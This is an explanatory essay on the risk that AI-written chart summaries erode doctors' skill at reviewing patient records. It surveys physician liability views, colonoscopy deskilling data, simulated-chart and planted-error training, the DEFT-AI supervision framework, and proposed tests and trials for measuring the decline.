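Doctors already expect to take the blame if an AI tool misleads them. For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians, from first-year residents to experienced clinicians, and showed them a mock-up of a tool that recommended drugs and doses on a screen resembling a patient's record. The title is one physician's description of the prescriber's responsibility. Another said that if the tool missed something really important, the physician would be responsible for killing the patient.

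The physicians were much less sure how the law would treat their use of the tool. They knew that clicking through a mandatory drug warning becomes part of the medical record, but not whether a court would treat opening the AI's explanation or correcting its mistakes the same way. One physician planned to avoid the tool's feedback feature and email the medical director instead, for fear of becoming liable for errors that nobody had caught. Such fears would reduce error reports even from doctors who are good at spotting errors.

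All but one of the physicians said they would start with the patient summary, make an initial decision, check it against guidelines and only then look at the AI's recommendation. This is a sensible way to avoid deferring to the recommendation, but it would offer little protection if AI had also written the summary, because their initial decision would rest on the text that most needed checking. The mock-up was not a chart summariser, so the physicians might be more careful when using one.

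The study recorded opinions, and courts may rule differently. Mansi and colleagues explain that US physicians have a legal duty to provide care that meets professional standards of skill and diligence. One interviewee had testified in a malpractice case in which a physician consulted another provider, departed from the guidelines and was liable for the harm. The interviewee expected the same standard to apply to AI advice. If so, a doctor who missed a faxed letter because the summary omitted it couldn't simply blame the software.

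Professional standards depend partly on what other doctors do. If most of them stopped opening scanned letters, a doctor who missed one could argue that her colleagues would have missed it too. A court might reject that argument, but the legal standard could still fall as doctors lose the skill.

Liability gives doctors a reason to check AI summaries, but it doesn't make them good at it. Wachter doubts that individual doctors would notice a decline in their own ability, even one obvious in data from thousands of procedures. A doctor could therefore check every summary conscientiously without knowing she had become bad at spotting omissions.

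## Ways to keep and test the skill

If doctors can't notice a decline in their own chart-review skill, hospitals have to prevent it or measure it. Educators and researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

| Measure | Link it mainly acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record before the summary | Less reading | Much of the time the summary saves |
| Scheduled work without AI | Less skill | Patients in those sessions go without the tool |
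| Later access for junior trainees | Less skill | Juniors keep the clerical work too |
| Simulated charts with feedback | Less skill | Staff time to build charts and teach |
| Planted errors in summaries | Weaker checking | Time spent on fictional patients |
| Supervisors who ask for the passage behind a claim | Weaker checking | Teaching time on rounds |

No trial seems to have shown that any of these methods prevents skill loss. VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*, a Vietnamese news article on AI and doctors' skills, reaches the same conclusion about the strategies it lists.

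### Practice on real charts

The simplest measure is for a doctor to read the record and write down what she thinks is going on before she opens the summary. CHEST Physician's *From chalkboards to chatbots* recommends this order for trainees using AI of any kind. Software could enforce it by hiding the summary until the doctor has typed a few lines, though she could still open a chatbot on her phone. Comparing her notes with the summary shows her what she missed and what the summary left out.

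In the Duke trial, reviewing an unfamiliar chart took 3.6 minutes longer without AI. A doctor who reviewed two such charts a day without AI would spend about 7 extra minutes a day, plus the time to read the summaries afterwards. In the model of practice and forgetting, which uses invented numbers, reviewing ten charts a week this way would keep her skill at 0.80, compared with 0.62 for 4 charts and 0.89 for 20. So she might keep most of her skill without reviewing every chart without AI.

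Clinicians can also schedule periods of work without AI, so that they don't see the summary at all. In a letter about the Polish colonoscopy study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "AI-off practice", meaning periods of routine work or simulation with the software disabled. They also propose that hospitals track performance with and without AI as separate indicators. They don't think all lost practice is harmful, since an endoscopist who puts less effort into watching for polyps may put more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider the loss unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is unavailable or wrong. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend AI-off sessions for endoscopy trainees.

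The Polish results cast doubt on this proposal. The endoscopists averaged at least 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the three months after the software arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, ordinary days without it were not enough to preserve the skill. Deliberate practice with feedback might work better, but nobody has tested that.

Delaying junior trainees' access to AI tools is meant to prevent never-skilling, in which trainees never learn a skill because AI does the work for them. Charles Binkley, AI ethics director at Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, says that an AI scribe should not write a medical student's first clinical note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Clinical reasoning isn’t going away’*. The equivalent for summaries would be to have residents read their first few hundred charts unaided.

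Juniors could lose a lot of time this way. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which AI scribes saved adopters an average of 13 minutes per eight scheduled hours, and saved residents 94. Summaries may save less time than scribes, but residents probably have the most to gain from them too. Raka and colleagues would introduce AI scribes only after trainees can write a sound note, and say research still has to establish when that is.

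### Simulated charts with feedback

The evidence is best for training on simulated charts. Holderried, Heine and colleagues (2014), in *Problem-Based Training Improves Recognition of Patient Hazards by Advanced Medical Students*, randomly divided 123 fifth-year students at the University of Tübingen into two groups. One group had 15 hours of chart-review training in the first week while the other learned ultrasound and practical procedures, and then they swapped. In the chart-review training, students attended lectures and built charts with hidden hazards for each other to discuss. Everyone spent half an hour reviewing an invented chart with 12 hazards before the first week, between the two weeks and after the second.

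| Group | Hazards found at the start | After week 1 | After week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-review training first | 21% | 42% | 54% |
| Chart-review training second | 17% | 29% | 63% |

After the first week, the trained students were 13 points ahead. The others had improved too, probably because the first test gave them practice, but the team could not rule out that the groups had talked to each other. The three charts described different illnesses, so students could apply at least some of what they had learned to a new kind of patient.

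Participants in the Oregon simulations made a similar gain after a much shorter feedback session. Stephenson and colleagues report that the weakest participants improved most, though some of that improvement would be regression to the mean. The Oregon team later ran a short version for 72 new doctors, described in *The Impact of Electronic Health Record–Based Simulation During Intern Boot Camp*, so this training can fit into a residency programme's first weeks.

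Few programmes seem to have studied practice on simulated charts. *The electronic health record as a teaching and learning tool*, a review of research on residency training, found only four studies that used simulated records. Two used the Oregon simulation, one taught diagnosis codes, and one taught compliance with federal rules. None of the four shows that such practice preserves the chart-review skill of a doctor who uses AI summaries for the rest of the year, or that it benefits her patients.

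### Planted errors in summaries

Simulated charts test how well people read the record, but a hospital could also test how well they check a summary by planting errors in one. Raka and colleagues propose this for AI-written visit notes, starting with a single obvious type of error and moving on to subtler ones. Some notes would be factually correct but emphasise the wrong things. Trainees would also estimate how many errors they had caught and compare the estimate with the true figure. Raka and colleagues haven't tested the plan, and they say no study has measured whether trainees catch errors in AI-written notes.

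A hospital could occasionally add a fictional patient to a doctor's list and plant an error in that patient's summary, since it can't leave a false statement in a real patient's summary. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and then notifies the screener that they were fake. Planted errors would also give doctors a reason to keep checking when real errors become rare.

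Regular audits with planted errors could also show whether error reports are falling because the summaries have improved or because doctors have become worse at spotting errors. If doctors catch 40% of planted errors, they probably catch about 40% of similar real ones, so the hospital can estimate the number of real errors by dividing the number of reports by 0.4. The table applies this to the three invented situations from the earlier example.

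| Situation | Real errors reported | Planted errors caught | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 12 | 40% | 30 |
| Later, with better summaries | 6 | 40% | 15 |
| Later, with less skilled readers | 6 | 20% | 30 |

Testing doctors with planted errors works only if those errors are as hard to find as real ones and doctors treat the fictional patients like any others. The hospital would need separate figures for omissions and false statements. It would also need many planted errors, because catching 40 out of 100 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 30% to 50%.

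### DEFT-AI and the passage behind a claim

On a teaching ward, an attending can check a resident's work by asking which passage in the record supports a claim. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) provide the best-known framework for such conversations in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They want doctors to be able to switch between efficient routine and careful problem solving, and cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model.

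The name of the DEFT-AI framework stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on AI engagement. AAAAI's *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), a handout for people who train allergy specialists, explains the first four steps.

1. **Diagnosis:** the supervisor asks the learner to reason aloud and to describe which AI tool she used and what she asked it. The supervisor is diagnosing the learner's thinking here, rather than the patient's illness.
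2. **Evidence:** the supervisor asks what supports and what contradicts her conclusion, and how she checked the AI's output.
3. **Feedback:** the learner reflects, with guidance, on what she needs to improve, including her use of AI.
4. **Teaching:** the supervisor teaches what was missing, such as a principle of evidence-based medicine or how to get the AI to explain its reasoning.
5. **AI engagement:** the supervisor recommends how she should work with AI in future. Oettl and colleagues describe two patterns from this literature. A "cyborg" works with AI on every part of a task, while a "centaur" divides the work and keeps some tasks for herself.

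Suppose a resident reports that the drowsy woman is not taking apixaban. When the attending asks how the resident knows, she opens the summary's source link and shows him the 12 June note, which says the drug is on hold. An attending who stopped there would accept a wrong answer, because the note does support the claim. He also has to ask who was supposed to decide whether to restart the drug and where that decision would be filed.

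Gleb Tsipursky, who runs an AI consultancy, describes a shorter exercise in his Medical Economics commentary *Saving time, improving training* (2026). The resident reads the summary and has to say which facts she would verify before the visit. This would suit a busy clinic, but she can only name facts that the summary mentions or that she knows to expect.

These conversations take teaching time and a supervisor who understands the tools. In a survey cited by CHEST Physician, only 24% of lung specialists felt comfortable teaching trainees about AI. According to Medical Brief, a medical news site, Abdulnour and colleagues developed the framework from more than 70 earlier publications on education, cognitive science and how people work with AI. The University of California, San Francisco now offers its teachers a session on the framework (UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT)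 AI*), but no trial seems to have tested whether the framework works.

### The endoscopists' curriculum

Unlike most specialties, endoscopy already has an agreed curriculum for AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published it as *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues). Between 90% and 99% of the voting experts supported each of its six statements. Under the curriculum, endoscopists should be competent at standard procedures, understand the basics of AI and train on the approved systems they will use. They should also know about automation bias and its opposite, unreasonable distrust of AI, and should not rely on AI alone for decisions.

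The sixth statement, the most useful for chart review, is that hospitals should monitor quality indicators such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing AI. Mori and colleagues add that a hospital might remove the software if results get worse, and might need a "washout period" without AI to see what endoscopists can do unaided.

All of this is expert opinion, because the society found no prospective studies to base it on. Mori and colleagues say there is no established way to eliminate the biases they describe. They also make no recommendation on whether trainees should have AI from the start or only after learning the basics, even though they say in their first statement that anyone using AI needs basic competence.

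### What hospitals say they are doing

Hospital leaders were openly discussing skill loss by late 2026. In September, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) quoted Banner Health's president of academic delivery as warning that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Banner puts every AI tool through a "scrutiny framework" before trainees get it. In October, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) described hospitals adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. According to Tanner, Eric Poon of Duke Health was still asking in November which skills doctors need to retain.

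Most of the training that hospitals have described is about the tools. *How health systems are tackling AI’s workforce readiness gap*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Seattle Children's teaches all staff the basics of AI, John Muir Health trains its staff on one tool at a time, and Nebraska Medicine encourages its staff to teach each other. This training may help clinicians recognise that summaries can be wrong, but it gives them no practice at reading charts. No hospital seems to have published results from testing how well its clinicians review charts without AI.

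### A yearly test of unaided chart review

A hospital could base a test of chart-review skill on the Tübingen and Oregon designs. Each clinician would review two simulated charts a year in the hospital's record software, with the summary tool switched off and 20 minutes for each chart.

Each chart would contain 12 planted problems that a careful reader should find. Some would be conflicts, such as a drug listed as stopped in one document and restarted in another. Others would be gaps, such as a recommended scan that nobody ordered. At least two would depend on a scanned letter or another document that is easy to overlook. Physicians from the relevant specialty would agree on the answers beforehand and mark the three or four problems that could seriously harm the patient.

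The chart would also contain eight decoys, which look like problems until the reader finds the explanation. For example, a dangerously high potassium result might come from a damaged blood sample, and a repeat test an hour later would be normal. Without decoys, a clinician could score well by flagging everything.

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Errors found | Share of the 12 problems reported, with the dangerous ones also scored separately |
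| False alarms | Share of the 8 decoys reported as real problems |
| Time | Minutes until the clinician says she has finished |

Suppose two doctors each find 9 of the 12 problems, but one reports 1 decoy and the other reports 5. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of problems found gives scores of 0.63 and 0.13. The second doctor would send many patients for unnecessary tests. Audit logs showing which documents each doctor opened would also be useful, because a doctor who never opened the cardiologist's letter needs different training from one who opened it and didn't see why it mattered.

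The charts used each year have to be equally hard, or an easier chart will look like an improvement in skill. The two Oregon charts were very close in difficulty. A hospital should still give different charts to different clinicians each year and rotate them, as the Tübingen team did, so that any remaining difference averages out.

A bigger problem is that practice raises scores on repeat tests. The Tübingen students who had not yet had chart-review training improved by 12 points between their first and second tests, enough to hide a substantial loss of skill. Clinicians should therefore do an unscored practice chart before their first test, and each year the hospital should compare their scores with those of similar colleagues taking the test for the first time. Feedback after the test would help patients, but it would also raise next year's scores.

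The test would be too imprecise to judge individuals. A doctor who finds half of all problems on average would often score 10 percentage points higher or lower on a 24-problem test by chance. For 100 doctors, the chance error in the average year-to-year change would be only about 1.5 points, so a real fall of 5 points should be visible. Hospitals should use the test to monitor groups and offer training, and keep it out of decisions about anyone's job.

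### The missing trial

A yearly test could reveal a decline but not its cause. To find out whether AI summaries cause the decline, researchers would have to randomly assign some clinicians to get the summaries early and others to get them late.

It would be best to assign residents by whole programme, because those on the same ward share patients and attendings. Half the programmes would give first-year residents summaries from the first day, and the other half would wait a year. Everyone would take the unaided test at the start and after 6, 12 and 24 months. The 12-month result would show whether early access slows learning. The 24-month result would show whether any gap had closed once both groups had had summaries for at least a year. Whether the gap would last is the least certain part of the never-skilling argument. A parallel trial could assign experienced doctors individually and test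 for deskilling.

Some residents should take the test again after a week of unaided work, to distinguish lapsed attention from a lack of skill. The researchers should also use audit logs to count the notes each resident opened. They should ask residents whether they use other AI tools, since those in the late group may use them instead.

The trial would not have to be very large. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, as the Tübingen team assumed, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power takes about 142 people in each group. UCLA already plans to include that many physicians in its trial of Epic's summaries. Assigning whole programmes requires more people, because residents who train together tend to have similar scores. With 20 residents in each programme and modest similarity (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the trial would need about 28 programmes.

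Time saved can't replace the unaided test as the main outcome, because a doctor who stops reading the record altogether saves the most time. Satisfaction can't replace it either. Becker's Hospital Review's *EHR strategy becomes a recruitment lever for health systems* reports that more than 75% of clinicians at Sentara Health in Virginia adopted AI-written discharge summaries, largely because physicians said the tool gave them time back. That is a real benefit, but physicians would probably report it whether or not their chart-reading skill was declining. Accuracy with the tool switched on is also a poor substitute, because good summaries can hide a reader's weakness until one leaves something out.

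Researchers may not have long to run this trial. Once every clinician has summaries, there will be no comparison group left, as happened with electrocardiogram machines. Hospitals still introducing the tools often do so in stages anyway, and they could choose at random which units go first.

### The cost to today's patients

If summaries help doctors, withholding them for practice could harm their current patients. In colonoscopy, if AI helps as much as it did in the pooled trials, doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients for every 100 procedures done without it. Budzyń and colleagues reply that many observational studies found no such benefit. They also suggest that the trials may exaggerate the benefit if doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without AI.

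A doctor can practice chart review without depriving her patient of the AI summary if she reads the record first and then uses the summary before making a decision. In a department of 20 doctors who each did this for two patients a day, the extra reading would take nearly two and a half hours of doctors' time daily, which could mean longer waits for other patients. Practicing on simulated charts also takes time but doesn't withhold anything from a patient.

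Some of that time benefits current patients directly. HFMA, an association of healthcare finance professionals, published a commentary arguing that hospitals should prepare to work without AI just as they keep backup generators for power cuts. Reading the chart before the summary helps more often, because a doctor who has already formed her own view is well placed to notice what the summary left out. Shifts entirely without AI are harder to justify, because the patient loses the summary and the doctor never finds out what it would have caught. They make most sense on quiet days, with a colleague checking the summaries afterwards for anything the doctor missed.
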